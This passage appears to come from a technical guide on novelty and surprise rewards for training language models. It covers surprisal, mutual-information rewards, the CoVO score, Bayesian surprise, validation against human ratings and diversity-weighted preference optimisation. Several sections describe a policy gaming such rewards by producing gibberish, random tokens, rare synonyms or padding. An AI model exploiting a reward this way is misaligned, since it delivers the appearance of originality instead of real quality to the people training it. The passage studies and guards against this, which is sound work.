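| is a river. | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| is a thief. | 0.5, 0.4, 0.01, 0.5 | 1.73 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| four random tokens | 0.00001 each | 11.5 | 100,000 | 11.5 |

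The score correctly ranks the thief above the river, but it ranks the random tokens far above both. Perplexity gives the same order with much larger gaps, which makes it a poor reward. If one response in a GRPO group has a perplexity of 100,000, it inflates the standard deviation so much that the other responses get almost identical advantages.

### All tokens or only the most surprising ones

Averaging hides a single good idea in a long text. If 40 tokens each have probability 0.5, the average surprisal is 0.69 nats. Changing one of them to a token with probability 0.01 raises the average only to 0.79.

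Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) faced an extreme form of this problem in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, because their model wrote up to about 25,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. They sampled 32 answers to each of 100 logic puzzles and measured how much the average surprisal varied between answers to the same puzzle. The standard deviation was 0.024 nats, because most tokens were formatting and connecting words that were about equally predictable in every answer. When they averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer, the standard deviation rose to 0.276 nats. It was almost the same with the top 200 tokens, and 0.18 with the top 10.

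They argue that averaging over all tokens would change the reward by only about 0.005, too little to matter. This argument doesn't fit their own formula, which divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. After that division, a spread of 0.024 counts for as much as a spread of 0.276. The better reason to use the top tokens is that they are more likely to mark places where the answer took an unusual turn, whereas small differences in the overall average may come from formatting.

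Averaging only the 100 most surprising tokens has two drawbacks. A longer answer has more tokens to choose from, so some of the length bias returns. The score is also easier to raise by adding a little noise. Suppose the hundredth most surprising token in an answer has a surprisal of 3 nats. Replacing it with a random token at 11.5 nats raises the top-100 average by 0.085, about a third of the standard deviation between answers. The same change would raise the average over 25,000 tokens by less than 0.0005, about a fiftieth of its standard deviation.

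### Which model does the scoring

A frozen reference model gives a text the same surprisal throughout training. Maniparambil and colleagues chose one for this reason, arguing that a target based on the current policy would drift as the policy learned and would stop encouraging diversity. They leave a full-scale comparison with scores based on the current policy to future work.

The drawback of a frozen model is that an idea keeps its score after it becomes common, as in the earlier example of eight metaphors about time. If the policy comes to write "is a thief" nine times out of ten, the phrase still averages 1.73 nats under the frozen model. Under the current policy it averages only 0.60, because "thief" now has a surprisal of 0.1. A score from the current policy avoids this drawback, but it can later reward a return to an old idea, as can a novelty score based only on sibling samples.

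A surprise score computed from the current policy also rewards diversity on average. This is because the mean total surprisal of a policy's samples, measured under the policy itself, is its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. A score computed from a frozen reference model does not reward diversity in this way.

A separate, larger model assigns probabilities based on its own training. It may give a low surprise score to a comparison that the small policy would almost never produce. It may also give low scores to more copied text, because it has memorised more. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) gives an example in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both wrote and scored poems. Asked for a happy sonnet, the model reproduced Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow" almost in full. The copy scored 0.017 for originality, measured by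 a form of surprisal explained below. This was the lowest score among that model's poems, and the highest was 2.4. A scoring model that had not memorised "My Shadow" would have given the copy a higher score.

The larger scorer adds a pass through a bigger network for every response. It may also split text into tokens differently from another model, in which case their scores should be compared using surprisal per character. If it is a chat model, it may assign high surprisal to anything outside the usual chat style, including good, plain prose.

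None of these choices solves the problem with noise, because random tokens are improbable under every competent language model, and a larger model may give them even lower probabilities. One way to deal with this is to add a second term that measures whether the response is relevant to the prompt.

### Mutual information in dialogue

The idea of combining surprise with relevance predates chatbots like ChatGPT. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop dialogue models from answering almost everything with "I don't know". In one experiment, four stock replies of this kind made up 32% of the model's output. Such replies are likely after almost any message, so a model that picks the most probable reply keeps picking them.

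They turned to mutual information, which speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s. For one prompt $x$ and one response $y$, the pointwise version measures how much likelier the response becomes once the prompt is known:

$$I(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

"I don't know" has a high probability both with and without the message, so its mutual information with the message is low. The second form of the equation, which comes from Bayes' theorem, expresses the same relation in reverse. A reply has high mutual information if someone who saw only the reply could make a good guess at the message.

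Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to the penalty for generic replies. Applying Bayes' theorem again gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y) = (1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda \log p(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can be dropped. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, the score still rewards replies that are probable after the message, which in theory should keep ungrammatical ones out. In practice, Li and colleagues found that some got through, because penalising $p(y)$ penalises fluent language as well as clichés. The ungrammatical parts tended to come late in a reply, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words.

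Their other version used the right-hand side. One model generated a long list of candidate replies, and a second model, trained to predict messages from replies, helped to rerank them. On Twitter conversations this raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred the new replies on balance, although they were told to favour replies specific to the message, the same quality the method selects for. The program used the score only to choose its output, not to train the model.

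A year later Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, turned mutual information into a reward. Their formula adds the forward and backward log probabilities, each divided by its own length:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{|x|}\log p_{\text{back}}(x \mid y)$$

Here $|y|$ and $|x|$ are the numbers of tokens. This formula rewards a reply for being both expected and relevant, so it does not reward surprise. Diversity had to come from the backward term and two other rewards. One penalised consecutive turns by the same speaker that were too similar. The other applied a surprisal score to the next turn, giving a turn more reward when the model assigned a low probability to eight dull replies to it, such as "I have no idea".

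The backward model has to be good for any of this to work. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation*, explain why. Nobody knows the true probability of a prompt given a response, so a builder substitutes a model's estimate $q(x \mid y)$. The average of $\log q(x \mid y)$, plus a constant, is then a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) \geq H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x \mid y)\right]$$

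where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the prompts. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true backward distribution and the estimate. If the backward model trains on the policy's own bland replies, it can learn to predict prompts from text that says little about them, and then it gives bland replies a high reward. Pan and colleagues trained theirs to recover the prompt from human replies and to fail on generated ones. A frozen backward model avoids this feedback loop, but it can still estimate badly.

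### The CoVO score

Franceschelli and Musolesi's 2025 paper starts from the same equation but makes surprise part of what it rewards. They call the result CoVO, for context-based value and originality. They put separate weights on the two parts of the mutual information and replace $\log p(y)$ by Bayes' theorem:

$$\lambda_1 \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda_2 \log p(y) = \lambda_2 \log p(x \mid y) - (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda_2 \log p(x)$$

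The last term again depends only on the prompt. Dropping it and renaming the weights $\lambda_v = \lambda_2$ and $\lambda_o = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ gives the score:

$$s(x,y) = \lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

With both weights set to 1, as in all the main experiments, the score is the log probability of the prompt given the response minus the log probability of the response given the prompt. The first term stands for value, on the reasoning that if you can guess from a poem that the request was "a sad sonnet", the poem is probably a sad sonnet. The second term, with its minus sign, is the response's surprisal and stands for originality.

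Two adjustments make the score usable. The first is to average each term over its tokens, which deals with bias towards either shorter or longer sequences. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that the raw product would favour shorter sequences. That is true of a term that rewards high probability, but the originality term rewards low probability, so it would favour longer ones.

The second adjustment compares each token with the most probable token at that position. The originality term becomes

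$$s_o = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\Big[\max_v \log p(v \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big]$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The value term gets the same treatment, with the opposite sign. If a hundred names are equally likely at some point in a story, each has a raw surprisal of 4.6 nats, but none is a surprising choice and all of them now score 0. In the example about time, if "river" is the top choice at its position and the other words are the top choices at theirs, the river sentence scores 0 and the thief sentence 0.85.

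This normalisation mainly changes the balance between the two terms and hardly affects how the score ranks several responses to one prompt. For the Llama poems, it cut average originality from 1.65 to 0.80, while value rose from −5.35 to −4.30. Without normalisation, surprise carried more weight in training and the poems became less grammatical.

For the value term, the scoring model also needs a request in its input, because a language model is unlikely to follow a poem with the instruction that produced it. Such a sequence is rare in ordinary text. For poems, Franceschelli and Musolesi give the model the sentence "Try to guess what instruction led to the following poem", then the poem, then the words "Write a". The score is the probability the model assigns to the rest of the instruction, such as "dark haiku poem of high, award winning quality". Only two of those eight words differ from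 prompt to prompt, so most of the average comes from words that don't help distinguish one instruction from another.

They tried two other wordings of the inserted request for each task. Most changed the value scores by less than 10%, but one changed them by 21% for a Qwen model, and the choice of wording noticeably affected that model's results after training. Computing the score also added 15 seconds to each training step in their mathematics experiment, which made training take 50% longer.

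### Why CoVO can still prefer noise

Equal weights make $\lambda_1 = 0$, which removes the part of the mutual information that rewarded a response for fitting its prompt. Only $-\log p(y)$ remains, the surprisal of the response without any prompt, an interpretation that Franceschelli and Musolesi also mention. If the probabilities were exact and there were no averaging, an equal-weight CoVO score would rank responses by how improbable they are as text, so it would rank noise highest.

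Averaging breaks the exact equality but does not remove the problem. Suppose the prompt has ten tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats. Four random tokens give no clue to it, so their value term is −2.0. The thief sentence gives some clue, so let its value be −1.5. Without the top-token adjustment, the scores are:

| Response | Value | Originality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a thief. | −1.5 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
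| four random tokens | −2.0 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

The value term would need about twenty times the weight of the originality term to rank the thief first. The Llama poems' measured value averaged −5.35 before the top-token adjustment, so a typical poem could gain at most 5.35 nats of value by making its prompt certain. Replacing the poem with random tokens would gain more, about 10 nats of originality.

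In practice, CoVO avoids noise mostly because of factors outside the formula. The policy starts as a fluent model and seldom writes pure noise, so training has few chances to reinforce it, and a KL penalty discourages movement in that direction. The later section on gaming covers the cases where these defences failed. A builder who wants the score itself to discourage noise more strongly can raise $\lambda_v$ above $\lambda_o$. This makes $\lambda_1$ positive again and, in Li and colleagues' notation, brings $\lambda$ back to a finite value. However, their safe range below 1 would require a negative $\lambda_o$, and the score would then no longer reward surprise given the prompt.

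The value term also measures relevance more than quality. A wrong solution to a math problem can reveal the problem as clearly as a correct one, and a response that repeats the prompt reveals it perfectly.

### Surprise that changes a belief

Another way to exclude noise is to count a text as surprising only if the observer learns something from it. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed such a measure, Bayesian surprise, in 2005. The observer starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses $h$ and updates them after seeing data $D$. The surprise is the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones:

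$$\text{BS}(D) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(h \mid D)\,\|\,p(h)\big) = \sum_h p(h \mid D)\log\frac{p(h \mid D)}{p(h)}$$

Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a source produces English and allows a 1% chance that it produces random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The first string of four random tokens makes the observer almost certain that the source is random, so its Bayesian surprise is $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats. A second such string barely changes the observer's beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Its surprisal is still 46 nats, because even an observer who knows that the source is random cannot predict which tokens come next.

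Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress reaches a similar result by another route. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since the text's surprisal is the length of its ideal code. Schmidhuber's proposal is to reward the improvement in compression that comes from learning. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights before learning and $\theta'$ for the weights afterwards, the reward for data $D$ is

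$$\text{progress}(D) = -\log p_\theta(D) + \log p_{\theta'}(D).$$

A model can't improve its predictions on text it already predicts perfectly or, in principle, on random text, which has no pattern to learn. The reward goes to text that is unfamiliar at first but follows a pattern the model can learn, such as a new verse form.

Both arguments depend on certain conditions. The observer has to keep what it learned. If the program resets its beliefs before scoring each response, it scores every random string as if it were the first, at the full 4.6 nats. Compression progress has a further problem with modern neural networks, because they can memorise random strings. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on a text with loss $L$, the loss on that same text falls by roughly $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, which is positive for noise too. A safer test is to train on one part of the data and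 measure the improvement on another. Learning the first verses of a poem may help predict the rest, but learning one random string does little to help predict the next.

Measuring progress also takes roughly four times as much computation as surprisal, because it requires a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The program must also undo the update before it scores a competing response, or the scores will depend on the order of the responses.

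### Measuring the size of an update

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022), in *DeepCreativity*, proposed a cheaper version that calculates an update without applying it. The scoring model reads the text, and one backward pass gives the change $\Delta w$ that training on the text would make to each weight $w$. Their surprise score is the average relative change:

$$S = \text{average over weights of } \left|\frac{\Delta w}{w}\right|$$

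Some surprise scores treat the model before and after an update as the prior and posterior of Bayesian surprise. But noise can also produce large updates, so a large update isn't necessarily a useful one. At the model's output, training on a token with probability $p$ pushes that token's logit up with a strength of $1-p$. By this measure the thief sentence averages 0.65 and the random tokens 1.0. The random tokens still score higher, but by a factor of 1.5, compared with nearly 7 for surprisal. The updates from unrelated tokens may also partly cancel when the program averages them. How these effects combine in the rest of the network has to be measured, so a builder should test the score on random text before using it.

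Dividing by the weight adds another risk, because a weight close to zero can have a very large relative change and dominate the average. Memory is also a practical limit, since the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter scorer takes 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

Franceschelli and Musolesi tested the measure on American poetry, using a scoring model trained on 19th-century poems. Surprise generally rose through the successive movements of the 20th century, except perhaps in the last, Confessional poetry. This is the expected direction, but ordinary surprisal would probably have risen too, so the result is weak evidence that the gradient adds anything.

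### AutoDiscovery

The most developed use of Bayesian surprise with language models is *AutoDiscovery*, a system for finding scientific hypotheses. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It receives a dataset but no research question. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data, runs the program and interprets the result.

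The system measures belief by repeated questioning. Before the test, the model judges $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, and answers yes $k$ times. After it sees the result, it judges $n$ times again and answers yes $k'$ times. Agarwal and colleagues represent its belief before and after as two Beta distributions, which are distributions over a probability between 0 and 1:

$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k), \qquad \text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1+k+k',\ 1+2n-k-k')$$

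If the model answers yes nine times out of ten before the test and never afterwards, the average belief falls from 0.83 to 0.45 and the Bayesian surprise is 4.1 nats. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5. This rule is strict because the posterior still includes the earlier answers. If a model goes from eight yes answers out of ten to three, most of its answers are now no, but its average belief is still 0.55 and the result does not count.

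These yes-or-no surprises guide a tree search, in which each new hypothesis builds on a chain of earlier ones. To decide which branch to extend, the system scores each branch by its share of surprising results so far, plus a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. This lets the search return to productive branches without abandoning the others. At the end, GPT-4o merges hypotheses that mean the same thing, so that a discovery worded in several ways counts only once.

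With a budget of 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the system found 5% to 29% more results that were surprising than other search methods did, as measured by changes in GPT-4o's own beliefs. People with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering also rated hypotheses from four versions of the system, each with a different reward. They were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise, compared with 11% when the reward came from asking GPT-4o whether a hypothesis was surprising, 15% when it came from asking whether it was interesting, and 21% when it came from asking whether it was useful. But they found the hypotheses from all four versions about equally interesting and useful.

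A search for surprising results also tends to select flukes. Among 500 tests on one dataset, some will give misleading results by chance, and a misleading result is more likely than a true one to contradict the model's predictions. Checking the surprising findings on data the search has not used would remove many of these flukes.

AutoDiscovery changes which hypotheses the system explores but does not update the language model's weights. The same score could serve as a training reward for a model that proposes hypotheses, but each hypothesis would require an experiment and $2n$ extra answers. The score is harder to apply to a poem, because a poem makes no claim that a program could test.

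## Checking the score against human judgement before training on it

None of the formulas so far measures originality itself, so a builder should check how well a score tracks it before training on that score. The basic test is to score a few hundred texts that people have rated for originality, then calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

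A single correlation across the whole collection can mislead. If stories get both higher scores and higher human ratings than slogans, the correlation will look good even if the score doesn't distinguish original stories from dull ones. Training usually compares responses to the same prompt, so the builder should measure the correlation within each prompt.

Answer length can also distort the comparison with human ratings. Beaty and Johnson (2021), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, had 171 people think of creative uses for a box and a rope, and four raters judged the answers. The automatic score was the semantic distance between the object and the answer, calculated from word vectors. When the researchers added the vectors of the words in an answer, the score correlated with the ratings at −0.37. Longer answers got smaller distances but higher ratings. When they multiplied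 the vectors instead, longer answers got larger distances and the correlation rose to 0.91. Length may therefore explain part of the high correlation as well as the negative one, and comparing only answers of similar length would show how much.

Disagreement between raters also limits how closely the score can correlate with their average rating. If half the variance in that average is noise, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. A useful benchmark is how well one rater predicts the average of the others.

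### Semantic distance and DSI

The 0.91 is a correlation between latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several noisy measurements have in common. A training reward has to use the noisy measurement itself. In the same study, correlations between a single rater and a single distance model ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. The latent correlation fell to 0.75 in a second sample and to 0.45 in a third, where people thought of uses for a brick.

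The same caution applies to the claim that divergent semantic integration (DSI), the average distance between the words of a story, explains up to 72% of the variation in human creativity ratings. That figure comes from a latent correlation of 0.85 across seven prompts. On individual prompts, Johnson and colleagues found correlations of 0.47 to 0.61, or 22% to 37% of the variation.

In the most successful test, word count and five other simple text statistics explained 53% of the variation in ratings, and adding DSI raised this to 66%. Results also varied between groups of writers. The correlation of 0.35 for superpower stories came from one group of students, while a second group given the same task produced the lowest correlation of all, 0.09. In the first group, a single rater's scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.83, though this figure is slightly inflated because the average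 includes that rater.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review, uses a correlation of 0.70 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for research on groups, and warns that even a score that meets it would not be interchangeable with human ratings. Only two of the correlations that Johnson and colleagues list for DSI are that high.

Builders should also collect ratings of quality, because a score can track novelty well and still be a bad reward. Beaty and Johnson reanalysed data from 62 people who had each thought of a creative verb for each of 20 nouns. Semantic distance, averaged per person, correlated at 0.73 with novelty, 0.49 with creativity and −0.81 with appropriateness. In a second sample, it correlated at 0.95 with novelty and −0.93 with appropriateness. They warn that a person could "hack" the score by answering with random words.

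### Surprisal and verbatim novelty

*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tested surprisal on 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Crowd workers had picked the most and least novel metaphors from groups of four. Surprisal under the smallest GPT-2 model correlated with the resulting novelty scores at 0.42. Letting the model read the whole sentence before predicting the word raised this to 0.50.

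Within each of three model families, the correlation was lower for larger models, and it was 0.31 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then used two sets of about 200 sentences, one written by linguists and one by GPT-4o, in which the same words appear in conventional and novel metaphors. Larger models generally did better on these sets.

Momen and colleagues suspect that word frequency explains the difference. In natural text, the words in novel metaphors tend to be rarer, so a score can do fairly well by detecting rare words. If so, a policy could raise its surprise reward by using a rarer synonym without adding a new idea. The result also means that a builder can't assume a bigger scoring model is better, and should run the test on several models.

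The linguists' set also contains a nonsensical sentence for each word, which Momen and colleagues left out. Anyone building a reward should put those sentences back in, because the reward has to separate novelty from nonsense. Momen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BERT could not clearly tell the two apart.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked whether unusual phrases made sense. They hired 26 professional writers to read passages from New Yorker fiction and passages by language models on the same subjects. The writers made 8,618 judgements of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense on its own and fitted its context. The researchers then used counts of word sequences in the models' training data to measure how improbable each expression was.

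An increase of one standard deviation in this n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. Writers still judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time. That figure is high partly because creative expressions are rare in any text, and the writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel. But a reward for n-gram novelty would still mostly reinforce phrases that professional writers don't find creative. It would also miss some good ones, since a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here".

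The relation also depended on who wrote the text. In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In passages by OLMo-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, each standard deviation of extra novelty cut the odds of fitting by about 38%, compared with about 16% for the older and smaller OLMo. A correlation measured on human writing may therefore overstate how well the score matches human judgement on a model's output, so the test set should include text from the model about to be trained.

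Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, changed how base models pick tokens to favour words far in meaning from the recent context. This roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences absent from the training corpus and made long copied passages a quarter as common. A language model used as a judge detected no difference from ordinary sampling at the level of ideas.

That judge's surprise ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from three human readers on 63 passages, but Ono Filho had chosen the passages to cover the whole range of the judge's scores, which can inflate a correlation. In one set-up, models often repeated their own earlier text word for word. The judge rated the repetition as surprising when the original was further back than the 600 tokens it could read, and a score with a limited memory has the same weakness.

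### Comparing the metrics with each other

If several metrics measured the same underlying originality, they would tend to agree. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared metrics on three kinds of text, each divided into a more creative and a less creative set. The metrics included perplexity; the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not appear word for word in a large web corpus; and an embedding score, the average distance between five core concepts that a language model extracted from each text. The more creative set comes first in each pair below.

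| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Concept distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people / by language models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 0.447 / 0.421 |
| Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 0.402 / 0.402 |
| Accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 0.420 / 0.435 |

Only the Creativity Index clearly separates any of the pairs, and only for plots. Even that gap depends on the minimum match length. On another reference corpus, the scores were 0.65 and 0.47 when the index counted matches of five words or more, but 0.92 and 0.87 when it averaged over minimum lengths from five to eleven words.

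The labels are also rough. Lu and colleagues treated every human plot as creative and every model plot as uncreative, so a metric could pass by detecting whether a human wrote the text. When annotators compared random pairs, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) avoided this problem in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* by collecting ratings for each story. They used 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, which casts more doubt on using authorship as a label for creativity.

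The Creativity Index correlated with the creativity ratings at only 0.07. With 200 stories, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.21. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with nearly all of the eleven qualities readers rated. So did the average distance between a story's sentences, a measure closely related to DSI. The largest positive correlation for any metric was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate readers found the story.

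A language model acting as judge did no better. It gave every model-written story full marks for creativity, and its ratings of surprise for the human stories were unrelated to the readers' ratings. Asking a model to find novel expressions may work better than asking it for an overall mark. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in pairs of passages, and the counts predicted expert writers' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did.

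### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

Suppose that the score $S$ and true originality $T$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Then

$$T = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to $S$. If a builder samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected originality of that response is $\rho\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For 16 samples $m_n$ is 1.77, so a correlation of 0.4 gives an average gain of $0.4 \times 1.77$, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The chosen response would be more original than the average response about 77% of the time. With a correlation of 0.07, the gain would be only 0.12.

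By the same formula, choosing the most semantically distant of 16 responses would raise creativity by 0.9 standard deviations and lower appropriateness by 1.4. This assumes that Beaty and Johnson's figures for the 62 people also hold for single responses.

The builder has to measure the correlation between the score and human judgement on responses like those they are choosing between. Sixteen answers by one model to one prompt usually vary less than a mixed collection of texts. If the standard deviation of true originality is half as large among them, and the noise in the score stays the same, a correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.21. Picking the highest-scoring answer then gains an average of 0.38 of this smaller standard deviation.

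### Why the estimate fails under training

According to the formula, stricter selection always gives more originality. This assumes the relation between score and originality stays the same at scores far above any in the test, where nobody has rated a text.

For example, suppose one response in a thousand is gibberish that scores 8 standard deviations above average but is 3 standard deviations below average in true originality. Among all other responses, the correlation between score and originality is still 0.4. A test on a few hundred texts would probably contain no gibberish, and even if it contained gibberish at the true rate, the correlation would fall only to 0.36. The table gives the expected originality of the highest-scoring response.

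| Samples to choose from | No gibberish | One in 1,000 is gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | −1.42 |

At 16 samples the gibberish hardly matters. At 1,000, at least one sample is gibberish 63% of the time, and it always wins.

Training with a KL penalty can also produce gibberish. If the reward is the score in standard deviations, the optimal policy writes gibberish 5% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 64% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A real policy may take a long time to reach that optimum, but once it has been rewarded for a little gibberish, it produces more, which gives training more to reinforce. The section on gaming describes what optimisation has produced in actual runs.

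### Adding adversarial samples

Since ordinary test sets contain few such texts, the builder has to add them. One way is to take 50 good answers and make several altered versions of each:

- the same words in random order
- a good answer to a different prompt
- a translation into another language
- the same answer with several sentences of padding

The builder then counts how often each kind of altered text scores higher than the original. Shuffling should lower the score sharply, and an off-topic answer should also score lower than the original. A faithful translation expresses the same ideas, so it should score about the same, and padding should never raise the score. The formula for each kind of score suggests which of these checks it is likely to fail.

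| Alteration | N-gram novelty | Embedding distance from other answers | Surprisal given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | Rises, as most word pairs are new | Depends on how much the embedding model uses word order | Rises sharply |
| Off-topic answer | Rises | Rises sharply | Rises, mostly at the start |
| Another language | Close to its maximum | Rises if the embedding model knows only English | Rises at the switch, then depends on how well the scoring model knows the language |
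| Padding | Rises if the padding is unlike other answers | Rises if the padding changes the topic | The total rises, but the average falls if the padding is predictable |

The builder should check these predictions on the actual scoring model. The check should also include random characters, a copy of the prompt, a famous poem and a passage repeated from much earlier in the text, since each exploits a weakness described above.

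The size of the gap matters as well as the count. A modest penalty for incoherence may be enough if shuffled text scores 0.2 standard deviations above the original, but if it scores 8 above, the penalty has to be very large, or the builder has to withhold the bonus from text that fails a separate test. The builder should also compare the altered texts with the answer that people rated most original. If shuffled versions of dull answers score higher than that answer, the score alone rewards the policy more for shuffling words than for producing the most original answer in the collection.

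### When a weak score can still help

Under the normal model, a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with human judgement picks the more original of two texts 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training averages over many thousands of comparisons, so even this small advantage can add up if the mistakes are random, but systematic mistakes, such as overrating texts with rare words, also add up.

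Light optimisation limits the damage from systematic mistakes in the score. Picking the best of 16 samples moves the output distribution at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the original policy, whichever score is used. Weighting a fixed set of preference pairs, the first of the two routes described earlier, is also fairly safe. Creative preference optimisation (CrPO), described in the next section, works this way, and people have rated the writing of models trained with it.

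Developers can also test, without training anything, how far a score can be optimised before human ratings stop improving. They sample 1,000 responses to each of a few dozen prompts, pick the highest-scoring response from random subsets of 4, 16 and 100 and from the full 1,000, and have people rate the selected responses without knowing which set each came from. If ratings rise as the subset size grows to 16 and then drop at 100, the score is useful for reranking a few samples, but a long training run would probably optimise the model past the point where the score helps.

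## Weighting preference pairs by novelty and surprise

In the offline approach, a program scores existing responses once, before training starts. The scores determine which preference pairs the model trains on, or how much each pair counts.

### Choosing pairs by diversity

In ordinary preference training, developers often sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the pairs are chosen. Its method, DivPO, takes the most unusual answer with a reward near the top as the preferred answer, and the most ordinary answer with a reward near the bottom as the rejected one.

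A threshold $\rho$ defines "close" as a percentage of the range of rewards. Suppose the rewards for a set of poems about time run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%. A poem that compares time to a thief and scores 7.5 can become the preferred answer, ahead of a river poem that scores 9.5. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO, and at 50% every answer is a candidate for the preferred or the rejected answer.

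DivPO uses the most ordinary of the bad answers as the rejected one, so it rarely trains the model against unusual nonsense. In one task, Lanchantin and colleagues added random pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep quality from falling.

That task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers from each model. For each attribute, they divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers, then averaged the three results. For the DivPO rows here, they used word frequency to measure how unusual an answer was.

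| Model | Different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, new pairs during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The abstract's figure of "45.6% more diverse" attributes is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. DivPO produced about six times as many different values as DPO. When trained offline on fixed pairs, it produced about twice as many. The untrained model's 24.1% overstates its diversity, because fewer than half its answers were valid and a smaller sample usually contains fewer repeats.

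The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, comes from a task in which the model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30% and unusualness measured by improbability under the model, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's. Their average reward was 6.4% lower, according to the same reward model that helped choose the training pairs. When an untrained Llama model expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's advantage in distinct words shrank to 15%.

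### Weighting by deviation

DivPO discards most of the answers it samples. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all their pairs and multiplied each pair's loss by a weight $\delta_w$, which is larger when the preferred answer is unusual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

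Diversified DPO weights each preference pair by the mean embedding distance between the preferred answer and all the other answers to the prompt. It first rescales these distances for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and their sum equals the number of answers.

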